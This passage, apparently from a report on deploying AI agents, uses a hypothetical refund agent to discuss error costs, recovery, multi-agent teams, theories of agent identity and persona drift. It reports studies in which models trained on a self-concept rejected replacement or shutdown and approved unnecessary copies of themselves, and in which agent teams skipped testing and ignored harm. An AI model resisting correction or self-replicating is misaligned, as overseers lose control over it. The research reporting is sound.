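Next, the deployer makes actions reversible where it can. The harness could hold each payment for one day, so that staff could cancel mistakes, and still meet Robin's promise of refunds within two days. If such measures cut the American retailer's cost per error from $200 to $50, the break-even error rate would rise from 2.5 to 10 per cent. The same agent, still wrong 5 per cent of the time, could then work without checks, because its errors would cost $25,000 a month and checking everything would cost $50,000. The lower cost per error depends on someone noticing the errors in time. A customer whose refund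 Robin wrongly refuses will probably complain, but one who receives too much may not.

A staged release limits how many customers a bad version can affect. The retailer might begin by having staff approve the agent's drafts, then let the agent decide 5 per cent of refunds alone while staff check each decision afterwards. With 500 such refunds a month and a normal error rate of 5 per cent, staff would expect about 25 mistakes, give or take five. A version with an 8 per cent error rate would make about 40, enough to stand out. The 15 extra mistakes would cost $3,000, compared with $60,000 if that version had decided every refund that month.

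Test results apply only to the configuration that produced them. Pan, Hong and Xie recommend that the deployer record every change to a model, prompt, tool or workflow and retest whatever the change affects. Switching to a newer model can make an agent worse, and one interviewed team kept older models running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agent's workflow.

According to Chatrath and colleagues, a deployer that changes only its reliability target or its estimate of review costs can recalculate from existing records. If it changes its definition of success, it can rescore saved runs that contain enough information. If it changes the model, harness or tools, or starts serving a different kind of customer, it has to run the agent again.

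Finally, the deployer needs a way to recover from failures. Restoring the agent to a saved point before the mistake is often not enough. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used Claude to analyse 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 runs, and that in 56 the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

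Restoring an agent doesn't undo its past actions, and the restored agent may repeat a payment. Conventional software prevents duplicates by attaching the same key to every retry of a request. A model writes its request afresh each time, so a key computed from the wording may differ between retries. The shop could instead compute the key from the order and item numbers, so its payment system could reject a second refund for the same kettle.

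Someone or something also has to notice that recovery is necessary. Wang and colleagues found that 72 per cent of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure occurred, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. They favour independent checks that use this evidence and compare the agent's beliefs with its surroundings. For example, a program could look up the purchase date again just before Robin sends a refusal.

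### When several agents share the work

Adding more agents does not guarantee more checking. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single Claude agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders all running on the same model. Each had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

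With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. A deployer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

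Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of members of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to try to fix the harm they noticed. Across models, the single agent's advantage shrank from 24 points to 4 once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than controlling them, so the analysis supports their explanation but doesn't prove it. The link was weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

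Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. A group chat brought only partial improvement in some models. It worked better to name one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the whole program's safety and the power to change any file. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the project manager, and on the sepsis task it brought teams back to the single agent's level. All the models were from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

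The shop could face the same problem if it divided Robin's job among three agents, one to read the complaint, one to check the purchase date and one to make the payment. Each could do its part correctly without any of them checking that the money was going to the right customer. To follow the study's approach, the shop would make one agent responsible for the whole refund and let it stop the payment.

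It still shouldn't count each extra agent as an independent safeguard. If one agent missed 10 per cent of wrong refunds and a second missed 10 per cent independently, only 1 per cent would get past both. But Pan, Hong and Xie cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so a second copy of Robin may miss many of the same mistakes.

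## Which thing is the agent: the model, the running process or the persona?

Whether a second copy of Robin is a second agent depends on which part of the system the word "agent" refers to. The shop rents its model from a provider that serves the same weights to many other firms. Each running copy of Robin has its own context, but all copies present the same persona and use the same stored notes, rules and code. Philosophers and engineers disagree about which of these must stay the same for an agent to remain the same, and so give conflicting answers even about an ordinary model upgrade.

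### Six candidates and four cases

The agent could be the model's weights or, more loosely, the whole model family, meaning every version and successor in a series. It could also be the running instance. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, define a "virtual instance" as the model taking part in a single conversation, regardless of which computers run it. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with threads, which are virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. Other candidates are the persona and, as *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* proposes, a stored bundle of identity, memory and code that can move between models.

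In the first of four cases, the shop switches Robin to a newer model. In the second, it copies Robin's memory into two processes. In the third, Robin and a bookshop's agent, Max, run on the same model. In the fourth, the shop gives Robin a new name and character.

| The agent is… | Model upgraded | Memory copied into two processes | Robin and Max share a model | Persona changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
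| The weights | New agent | One agent | One agent | Same agent |
| The model family | Same agent, if the new model is in the family | One agent | One agent | Same agent |
| The running instance | New agent | Two agents | Two agents | Same agent |
| The thread | Same agent | Two equal continuations | Two agents | Same agent |
| The persona | Same agent, if the persona survives | One agent, if both present it | Two agents, if their personas differ | New agent |
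| The stored bundle | Same agent, if someone with authority approved the change | Two copies, one authorised successor | Two agents | Same agent, if someone with authority approved the change |

These accounts have different purposes. Beckmann and Butlin ask which thing, if any, has the beliefs and desires that people attribute to language models. Chalmers asks what people are talking to, and refers only to "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". The stored bundle is an engineering proposal and involves no claim about minds.

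None of the candidates is a particular computer. A provider may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single processor can handle many conversations at once. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* credits Chalmers with a comparison to Amazon's shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one cart to the shopper.

### When the model is upgraded

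Suppose the provider switches Robin to a newer model halfway through the kettle conversation. For Chalmers, the customer is still dealing with the same entity, because the new model takes over the conversation from the old one. Beckmann and Butlin disagree because of how models process text.

For each token, the model's attention layers calculate a key, which indicates what kind of information is present, and a value, which holds the information. The software stores both in a cache. At each later token, the model calculates a query, compares it with the stored keys and draws in the values whose keys match best. These values can hold more than the words themselves. When researchers had Claude write a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the second line began and then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

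A new model can't use the old cache, so it has to read the transcript and build its own. If the switch came partway through the second line, the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation involves two minds in succession. Moving the same model to another server is different, because the model rebuilds almost the same cache when it rereads the transcript there.

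This is a good reason to expect a plan in progress may not survive an upgrade, but the argument applies within a single conversation. Between separate chats, only the stored note of Robin's promise connects one instance to the next, whether or not the model has changed.

*Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* builds its account on stored material of this kind. It defines the persistent agent at time *t* as

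*Pₜ* = (*Iₜ*, *Mₜ*, *Bₜ*)

where *I* is the agent's identity record, *M* is its private memory, including unfinished work, and *B* is its body of code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, the program that runs it (such as Codex), the host computer and the chat account are all replaceable. The three stored parts can change too, as long as each change is recorded and authorised.

The paper describes moving an established agent from Codex to Anthropic's Claude Code, which replaced the model and the surrounding program together. The agent's identity record, memory, code version and 22 old task numbers all survived. In five further human-supervised trials, agents moved from Codex to Muse and back and completed a simple arithmetic task at the first attempt. These trials show that an agent's records can move intact, but they do not show, and the paper does not claim, that the agent behaves the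 same way afterwards.

### When two processes have the same memory

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed cases in which one person's mental life continues in two people. The same puzzle arises if the shop copies Robin's memory into two new processes and shuts down the original. Robin can't be identical to both, because they would then be identical to each other, and one might grant a refund that the other refuses. Picking one of them as the real Robin would be arbitrary. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which can hold with both successors, rather than identity.

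Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, identify an artificial agent's functional self by its present memories, beliefs and goals and by how these guide its behaviour, regardless of their history. Two processes with the same contents are therefore two instances of one self. An upgrade keeps most of these contents, though the new model may use them differently.

History doesn't matter on this account, so an invented past that a system starts with is also part of its self. Yoshizawa and Kanai don't claim to settle which individual is which, and their account would be a poor guide to who did what, because a copy of Robin could remember paying a refund that another process paid.

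Both copies also contain the note that Robin owes a customer £40, so the shop could pay her twice. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* argues that copying an agent's memory does not copy its authority. In its design, the software prepares for a move by stopping the old process from taking new work and raising a number that shows which process is in charge. It then saves the agent's records, checks them and loads them in the new location. If the old process later tries to act with an outdated number, the software rejects the attempt. This protection works only where actions pass through software that checks the number, so a stray copy with a working payment key could still pay the £40 again.

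### When two agents share a model

If the agent were its weights, Robin and Max would be one agent, along with every other product built on the same model. The term "the agent" could not then be used to distinguish the kettle shop's refunds from the bookshop's. Chalmers rejects this view for other reasons, which Beckmann and Butlin summarise: a model is an abstract mathematical object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between settings to fit one set of beliefs and desires.

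Murray Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, denies that anyone has to choose a single candidate. He finds that what "I" could refer to in a chatbot's output depends on the context. If a chatbot writes that it is still learning and that the conversation will help it improve, "I" must refer to something beyond that conversation, because any training on the exchange would come later. But if a user objects to a statement from another chat window and the chatbot denies having made it, "I" makes sense only if it refers to the current conversation.

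Robin's messages would have the same ambiguity. "I can refund faulty goods within 60 days" applies to every instance, while "I refunded you this morning" describes the work of one. Shanahan's analysis leaves out tool use and memory between conversations, so it doesn't fully cover a deployed agent. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), he suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might make it more legitimate to speak of an agent's selfhood.

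### When the persona changes

The shop can rename Robin and make its tone more formal by editing a few lines of the system prompt. If the agent is its persona, this edit creates a new agent, even though the model, the memory and the outstanding promises stay the same.

Beckmann and Butlin avoid that result by defining a persona more narrowly, as a stable set of beliefs, values and traits that recurs across conversations and has an identifiable basis inside the model. Their main example is the helpful assistant that developers train. A name or a part to play is only a role on top of that persona. They cite tests in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. On this definition, Robin would survive a change of name but perhaps not a long conversation that pushed the model out of its assistant character.

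Two views define a mind partly by its persona. On the instance-persona view, a mind lasts for the part of a conversation in which one persona is active. On the model-persona view, a mind is the machinery in a particular model that produces a persona, so every conversation with the same assistant persona on that model involves the same mind.

One objection to the instance-persona view is that people survive changes of character. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became impulsive and irreverent after an iron rod passed through his brain, but he is usually regarded as the same man. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a human being has a continuing body and a language model has nothing equivalent. They accept that memory is a harder problem, because a new persona can access everything earlier in the conversation. The model-persona view has the opposite weakness, because it treats separate conversations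 as belonging to one mind even though no memory connects them. If two customers told two instances incompatible things, that mind might believe both.

An experiment by Beckmann and Butlin suggests that a persona carries over from one reply to the next partly through the values the model has cached for its own earlier replies. They gave the open model Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. In one version, they shifted those cached values towards the assistant character and left the text unchanged. They then asked the model ten times in each version who it was. It always answered that it was a "ghost in the machine" in the unaltered version and a language model in the altered one. The experiment covered only one model and one conversation.

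### Self-descriptions that nothing supports

An agent's answer to "who are you?" is not enough to establish what the agent is. Perrier and Bennett (2026) distinguish three layers of identity: the description an agent gives in text, the goals and policies that currently direct it, and the settings, memory and permissions in its software. They call it a grounding failure when the software does not support the description. In their example, an agent answers that it never stores personal data while its memory module saves raw conversations to disk. The model generates that answer from its context, which may contain nothing about what the memory module does.

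An update could cause the same failure in Robin. If an engineer removed the £100 check from the harness but left the rule in the system prompt, Robin could keep telling customers, consistently but falsely, that a supervisor approves every large refund.

Perrier and Bennett propose logging which parts of an agent's identity are active at each step, to detect such failures and the gap in time between a rule and the facts it applies to. One score measures how often every part appears at some point in a time window, and another measures how often all the parts appear at the same time. Retrieving more documents can raise the first score and lower the second, because long passages may push some of the identity instructions out of a limited context.

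Perrier and Bennett also show that prompting can repair only some changes. If *D* is the set of parts that have changed and *P* is the set that a prompt can control, prompting can restore at most |*P* ∩ *D*| / |*D*| of the original identity. If a prompt can restore only one of four changed parts of Robin's setup, the limit is a quarter, however well Robin then describes itself. These results follow from the definitions, and the paper leaves measurements on real agents to future work.

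### Training a model to identify with one candidate

A self-description can still affect a model's choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained 25 versions of five open-weight models, each to identify with its weights, running instance, model family, goal or preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short dialogues that described what "I" referred to, what else would count as the same self, and what would change or end it. Another model checked that the dialogues contained no preferences, intentions or value judgements.

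Hao and Ho then presented written scenarios in which the model checked records for a service and had to approve or decline a change. One change would replace the model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones. Others would end the running process, retire the model family, or replace the goal or the preferences. Further scenarios described an identical copy running elsewhere, and a plan to shut the model down and give its work to a substitute.

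| Trained self | Rise in rejection of the change that ends it | Identifies an identical copy as itself | Accepts an identical substitute | Accepts an unrelated substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Instance | 52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Family | 27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
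| Preferences | 24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |

Training mostly did not make the models more resistant to change in general. When a proposal affected something other than the self a model was trained to identify with, the average rejection rate fell in 14 of 20 comparisons. Models trained to identify with their family became 17 to 35 points less likely to reject changes to anything else.

Responses to copies also largely followed the definitions. Models trained to identify with their weights often refused to have those weights deleted, but usually agreed if an identical copy would continue elsewhere. Models trained to identify with the running instance refused either way, because their process would end in both cases. Models trained to identify with their model family scored low on recognising a copy, partly because many of their answers described both systems as members of one family instead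 of calling the copy "me".

All the models except those trained on the instance also approved an unnecessary copy of themselves in 42 to 53 per cent of responses, up from 15 per cent. Approval for copying an unrelated system rose too, from zero to between 16 and 29 per cent. Much of the first increase therefore reflects a greater tolerance of copying in general, although Hao and Ho interpret it as a preference for self-replication.

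Hao and Ho also describe *The Artificial Self* (2026), in which Douglas, Kulveit and colleagues used system prompts to change what a model treated as itself. Douglas and colleagues argue that this can alter the model's behaviour as much as changing its goals.

Hao and Ho's evidence comes from specially trained models choosing between options in imagined situations. None had tools or access to its own weights, and each version came from a single training run. One original model, gpt-oss-120b, refused to answer so often that only 9 of its 64 responses could be used to calculate its starting rate for the weights proposal. The study gives developers who train models on descriptions of themselves a reason to test whether deployed agents resist updates, but it does not show that they do.

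### "The same agent" before and after an update

Suppose the shop moves Robin to a newer model on 10 December but keeps Robin's name, notes and rules. Robin refuses a refund on 8 December and grants one in an identical case on 12 December. If the agent is its weights, two different agents made these decisions. This is the right view for testing, because an error rate measured on the old model may not hold for the new one.

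If the agent is the running instance, the update makes less difference, since different agents may already have handled two refunds on the same afternoon. An investigator who wants to know why a customer was refused needs to look at the specific instance, because each has its own context. If the agent is the thread, separate chats also have different agents, but an update in the middle of a conversation would leave the agent the same.

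On the family view, the same agent made both decisions if the new model belongs to the same series as the old one, but not if the shop switched to an unrelated model. Models in the same series can still behave differently, however. If the agent is its persona, Robin is the same agent as long as it keeps its character. This fits the customer's experience but could mislead her if the new model applies the refund rules differently.

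The stored bundle is the most useful candidate when an agent has to keep promises. Robin remains the same agent after an update if the shop authorised the update and carried over Robin's identity record, memory and rules. A payment promised on 8 December is then still on record on 12 December, but Robin may decide the next case differently. A claim that "the same agent" acted before and after an update should therefore specify what stayed the same. A manager who reads "same notes and rules, new model" can tell that Robin's promises still stand and that its tests need repeating.

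## Can an agent keep its identity through a long deployment?

An agent can lose its persona during a long deployment even when its stored records stay intact. In one documented case, the harness stopped sending the text that defined the persona, and the agent began to identify itself as the underlying model. In other experiments, the text stayed in place but its influence faded over a hundred exchanges.

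Most of this research is about whether an agent's persona stays the same over time. Whether the agent keeps its promises depends more on its stored notes than on its persona.

### Five measurements

In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett turn the four conditions from their earlier paper into scores and add a fifth, recovery. Every score runs from 0 to 1.

| Metric | What the tester does | What the score measures |
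|---|---|---|
| Identifiability | Starts the agent many times from the same prompt and asks who it is | Share of answers that match the expected identity |
| Continuity | Asks about facts from earlier in the same session | Share of correct answers |
| Consistency (across rewordings) | Asks the same question in several wordings | Share of pairs of answers that agree |
| Persistence | Asks the agent to describe itself and its goals in successive sessions | How close each description is to the next |
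| Recovery | Misleads the agent, then corrects it | Share of the change that the correction reverses |

Suppose the shop asks Robin, in four different wordings, how long customers have to return a faulty kettle. Three answers give 60 days and one gives 30. The four answers form six pairs, three of which agree, so consistency is 0.5.

The recovery score uses *d*, a measure of how far apart two descriptions are in meaning:

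*R* = max(0, 1 − *d*(corrected, original) / (*d*(misled, original) + ε))

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a forged message moves Robin's account of its rules 0.8 away from the original and a correction from the shop reduces that distance to 0.2, recovery is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

The formula for persistence has a flaw:

*P* = (1/(*D* − 1)) Σₜ max(0, 1 − *d*(*Fₜ*, *Fₜ₊₁*) / (*m* + ε))

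*D* is the number of sessions, *Fₜ* is the agent's description of itself in session *t*, and *m* is the largest distance between any two descriptions. With two sessions, the only distance, *d*, is also the largest, so the formula reduces to ε/(*d* + ε). If ε is 0.001, a trivial change of 0.02 scores 0.05 and a drastic change of 0.9 scores 0.001, both close to zero.

The opposite error can occur over many sessions. If Robin's description moves the same small distance in the same direction every day, the score is 1 − 1/(*D* − 1). After 31 daily checks that is 0.97, even if Robin has become unrecognisable. A tester could avoid both errors by measuring how far each description is from the first and dividing that distance by a tolerance fixed in advance.

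The paper's experiments are early and limited. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, generated the agent's profile, played the agent and evaluated its answers. The main results are all 0 or 1. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments, though Perrier and Bennett caution that a less strict matching rule could give a higher score.

The persistence experiment compared only two sessions. An agent that could retrieve notes from the first session and one that could not both received perfect scores, yet the agent with the notes then planned worse. A more useful result is that parts of an agent's identity changed separately. In one experiment, the agent's role and version had changed considerably by the sixth turn while its catchphrase stayed fairly stable, so a single score would not show which part had changed.

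### When the harness drops the persona

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul replied to an ordinary greeting as if Paul were someone else. It also told its user it could not send messages on Discord, the chat service they were using. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 in a customised version of OpenClaw, a harness for always-on agents. The harness regularly sent the model an automated message, called a heartbeat, to make it check whether anything needed attention.

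David Fraile Navarro, who investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that repeated heartbeats had displaced the persona. But in 46 tests that kept the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the incident, the agent never failed. He found the cause in the harness's source code, which added the persona to the system prompt when starting a session but not when resuming one. In a test session, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters on the first turn to 27,478 on the second, while the 21-message conversation history remained complete.

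Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault on purpose. Each session in the main experiment received 1, 3, 7 or 15 heartbeats, followed by the original greeting. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise the chat channel, or answered the user with the fixed phrase for acknowledging a heartbeat.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Harness sends the persona on every turn | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
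| Harness sends the persona only on the first turn | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| Persona missing, but the previous exchange was a human conversation rich in detail about Paul | The agent treated Paul as someone else in 0 of 20 sessions |
| Harness restores the persona in time for the greeting | 10 of 10 sessions rescued |
| Tester asks who is speaking after an apparent recovery | 1 of 18 agents answered as Paul |
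| Tester asks the same of agents that had the persona throughout | 17 of 17 answered as Paul |

A single heartbeat was enough to cause failure in all ten sessions that received only one, and more heartbeats did not raise the failure rate. Losing the persona text did not always cause failure, because a recent human conversation could sustain the persona for a time. The heartbeats were automated and also contained almost nothing about Paul, so the experiment can't separate the effect of automation from the effect of content.

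Resending the persona on every turn is therefore a well-supported remedy for this fault. Someone else reported the same problem three months after the incident, and OpenClaw's developers made resending the default. They kept the old behaviour as an optional mode, so some deployments may still have the fault. The evidence comes from one model and one harness, and the tests compressed the heartbeats into a short time.

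The missing text also contained the heartbeat instructions and information about the chat channel. If Robin's harness made the same mistake, the model could lose the 60-day refund rule along with Robin's name, but the £100 check in the harness would still work.

### Why the conversation could look normal

In the original incident, the user replied that they were reading the messages on Discord, and the agent went back to chatting as Paul. The same correction restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of the 37 failed sessions, and even in those the recovery was usually superficial. When Fraile Navarro asked the recovered agents "who am I talking to right now?", nearly all identified themselves as Claude, and a few added that Paul was the bot's name or role. Agents that had kept the persona text also mentioned the underlying model, but they spoke as Paul.

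The counts of 1 of 18 and 17 of 17 come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro developed after the original one led to disagreement. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the change.

A user sees the conversation but not the system prompt, so the user could not see that the persona text was gone. The history still contained earlier exchanges with Paul, which gave the model enough information to reply appropriately. Most conversations never require an agent to identify itself. When Fraile Navarro removed the name "Paul" from the greeting, none of ten agents treated Paul as someone else, but all ten called themselves Claude when asked directly.

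The software that delivered messages could remove further evidence of the failures. Of the 37 failed replies, it would have discarded 9 because they contained little except the heartbeat acknowledgement. It would have delivered the other 28, but would have cut the acknowledgement from the end of 19 of them.

Fraile Navarro distinguishes a represented identity, which appears somewhere in the context, from an enacted identity, which the agent speaks and acts as. Searching the conversation for Paul's name would have found the represented identity but missed the fault. A deployer can detect the fault more directly by logging the full input to every call and having the harness compare the system prompt with the approved version.

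### When an agent leaves something out

A direct question exposed the change in Paul, but an open-ended self-description can make an agent seem to have lost part of its identity when it hasn't. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) presents PAI-Bench, which tests three abilities separately. Recall is giving a fact about the agent's identity when asked. Composition is combining several such facts into a coherent self-description. Enactment is applying the identity's values and habits to a new decision. Robin might recite the 60-day rule when asked, leave it out when introducing itself, and still apply it correctly to a toaster bought 75 days ago.

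Zhao and Zhao created 16 artificial identities and installed each on three versions of GPT-5.6, for 48 combinations. Each identity included a name, a mission, a form of address for a human collaborator and a "parent", the earlier identity the agent was said to descend from. The harness loaded the identity file at the start of every conversation.

All 48 agents named their parent when asked directly. They then had to describe in four sentences who they were, where they came from, what they were there to do and how they addressed their collaborator. Only 1 description named the parent and 14 gave the agent's name, but 42 included the form of address.

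The wording of the request explains much of this. "Where you come from" does not clearly ask for a parent, and a shop clerk might answer with her home town rather than the manager who trained her. In a follow-up with eight identities, Zhao and Zhao asked explicitly for the name, parent, mission and form of address. Seven descriptions then contained the name, parent and form of address together, up from none.

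Wording elsewhere in the context also affected how agents described themselves. The startup text gave the agent's software its own label, and most agents used that label. When Zhao and Zhao replaced it, the number of descriptions that included the agent's own name rose from one to seven out of eight, but still none mentioned the parent.

When an agent leaves a fact out of its self-description but can still supply it and act on it, the omission is therefore weak evidence of lost identity. Such omissions may still matter. In another test, one model described an unrelated project fully correctly in 27 of 32 cases, but itself in only 14 of 32. The number of facts was the same, though describing a project is a different task from describing oneself.

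The choice of judge also affected the results. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra graded the same 768 answers, and the average overall score Claude gave was 12.5 percentage points lower. They gave identical grades to only 48 per cent of answers. A deployer that changed judges between two monthly checks could record a large loss of identity in an agent that had not changed. Counting the answers that contain a specific detail, such as the parent's name, avoids this problem but can miss a correct paraphrase.

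Zhao and Zhao collected one answer per condition and did not check the scores against human judgements. They also compared separately installed agents, so the study shows how to test an identity but not how well one lasts over months of use.

### Personas in long conversations

A persona can lose its effect even when it stays in the system prompt. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the personas of eight fictional characters, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat, and ran dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews about the character, and others were made up of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. The researchers cut each dialogue at evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut to compare a model's answers after short and long histories.

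In both kinds of dialogue, the characters faded and the models moved towards the way they behave without a persona. This happened faster when the models were handling ordinary requests. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from the model's default answers had fallen by 41 per cent. The dialogues fitted within each model's context window, so lost text was not the cause. The characters faded less in larger models, but still measurably.

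How much a fading persona matters depends on its purpose. Luz de Araujo and colleagues give the example of a tutor that should teach by asking questions but may gradually start giving answers. Users of a companion may react strongly if its character fades. A shop might not mind if Robin became less chatty, particularly since the models generally followed instructions better without a persona. Robin's role is also much closer to a model's default behaviour than a vampire's is, so there is probably less of it to fade.

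These dialogues were artificial and longer than 99.99 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot exchanges. Few customers will talk to Robin for 100 rounds, but an always-on personal agent could have conversations that long.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model kept its default manner as an assistant during 57 real sessions, mostly of coding, with up to 2,484 user requests. At different points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the test could not affect later work. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A model that said it had no preference after the filler might choose Python after the real session.

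On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 3, after the real text than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, tested mainly with Claude Sonnet 5, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards, so it was not a gradual drift. It affected the model's manner and willingness to state preferences, but hardly changed its answers to direct questions about identity. Text from unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the session's particular history was not responsible.

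The size of the effect is uncertain. The average gap across the sessions was only 0.165 points with the main judge, and the direction of the average gap varied across five judges. Models also differed widely. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 changed by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly changed.

Resetting the context is a doubtful remedy. Compacting the history 169 times made almost no difference on average. Removing the history would also remove information the agent needs, since models continued a coding task more accurately when they had the real file paths and error messages.

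A short reminder worked better. Ding and colleagues inserted an exchange of about 78 tokens stating that the model was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences and demonstrating how to format an answer. Nearly all the models then returned to their default manner. But the reminder partly dictated the answer to a question about a favourite language, and on separate formatting tests, a similar exchange that did not mention the persona worked just as well. The reminder can reset an agent's manner with few tokens, but its success doesn't show that the agent had lost an identity and regained it.

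### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the default assistant persona in the activations of three models with downloadable weights: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes text.

The researchers prompted each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked it the same 240 questions in each role. After removing answers that did not fit the role, they averaged the activations to get one vector (a list of numbers) per role. They did the same for the model's normal answers. They then subtracted the average role vector from the vector for normal answers and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how closely its current activity resembles its default persona.

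To see how the position changes, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed close to the assistant persona when helping with coding and writing, but moved away from it when users sought emotional support or discussed whether AI is conscious. The user's latest message explained between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. Much of the drift therefore reflects what the user is currently asking about, and a practical question can bring the model back to the assistant persona.

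Ding and colleagues did find a change after coding sessions, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues' results. Ding's team scored answers to personal questions asked after real work, whereas Lu's team measured activations during short, simulated conversations about code.

Distance from the assistant persona made harmful answers more likely, though the link was moderate and depended on the role. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant persona, but the demon role produced more harmful answers.

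Lu and colleagues then limited the movement with a method called activation capping:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the model's activation vector, *v* is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along the axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. If *τ* is 5, the formula raises a position of 3 to 5 by adding 2*v* to *h*, and leaves a position of 7 unchanged.

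The researchers applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to agree to harmful requests. The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent without lowering the models' overall results on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and emotional intelligence. In one simulated conversation, the unmodified Llama encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people.

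Capping protects the developer's default persona, which may differ from the one a deployer has chosen. With the cap on, Qwen still played a broker of insider information but steered requests towards legal alternatives. The maker of a companion with a strong character would have to test whether it keeps that character under a cap. The method also requires access to the model's internal calculations, so a shop that rents its model can't apply it alone. The three models tested were not the most capable available, and none used a reasoning mode.

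### Storing identity in several places

Another approach is to give an agent several records of who it is. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, takes the idea from the case of Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Jimmie could not form new memories, but he still responded to music and performed tasks he had learned. Menon argues that human identity survives such damage because it depends on several systems, while an agent's usually depends on a single store.

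Menon calls each lasting record that supports an agent's characteristic behaviour an identity anchor. An agent has resilience of degree *k* if its identity can survive the loss of any *k* − 1 anchors. His open-source program, soul.py, has two anchors, one file that describes the agent's personality and values and another that logs its past interactions. He also proposes four files that have not been built. They would cover learned procedures, the importance of particular memories, relationships with people, and a summary of core traits for detecting drift.

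If each anchor contributes a share *w* of the agent's identity, the amount left after anchor *j* fails is at least

1 − *wⱼ* − Σᵢ *δᵢ*

where *δᵢ* is the damage to each surviving anchor that relied on the lost one. If the log accounts for 0.3 of Robin's identity and its loss weakens the other files by 0.1 in total, at least 0.6 remains. Nobody has measured such shares for a real agent. Menon also acknowledges that the independence of the anchors is untested, and that nobody has yet shown that the full design works.

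The Paul incident gives some support for a second anchor, because a rich human conversation could sustain the persona after it had disappeared from the system prompt. But a single heartbeat usually ended that protection. The incident also shows why more files may not help. In the simplest version of soul.py, the harness copies both files into the system prompt, so omitting that part of the prompt would remove both anchors at once.

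Backups are more useful when they control the agent's actions through different mechanisms. The shop could state the 60-day rule in Robin's system prompt and also have the harness check the purchase date before each payment. If the harness failed to resend the prompt, Robin might stop using its name and promise a refund on the 75-day-old toaster, but the harness would still block the payment.

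## What has gone wrong with deployed agents?

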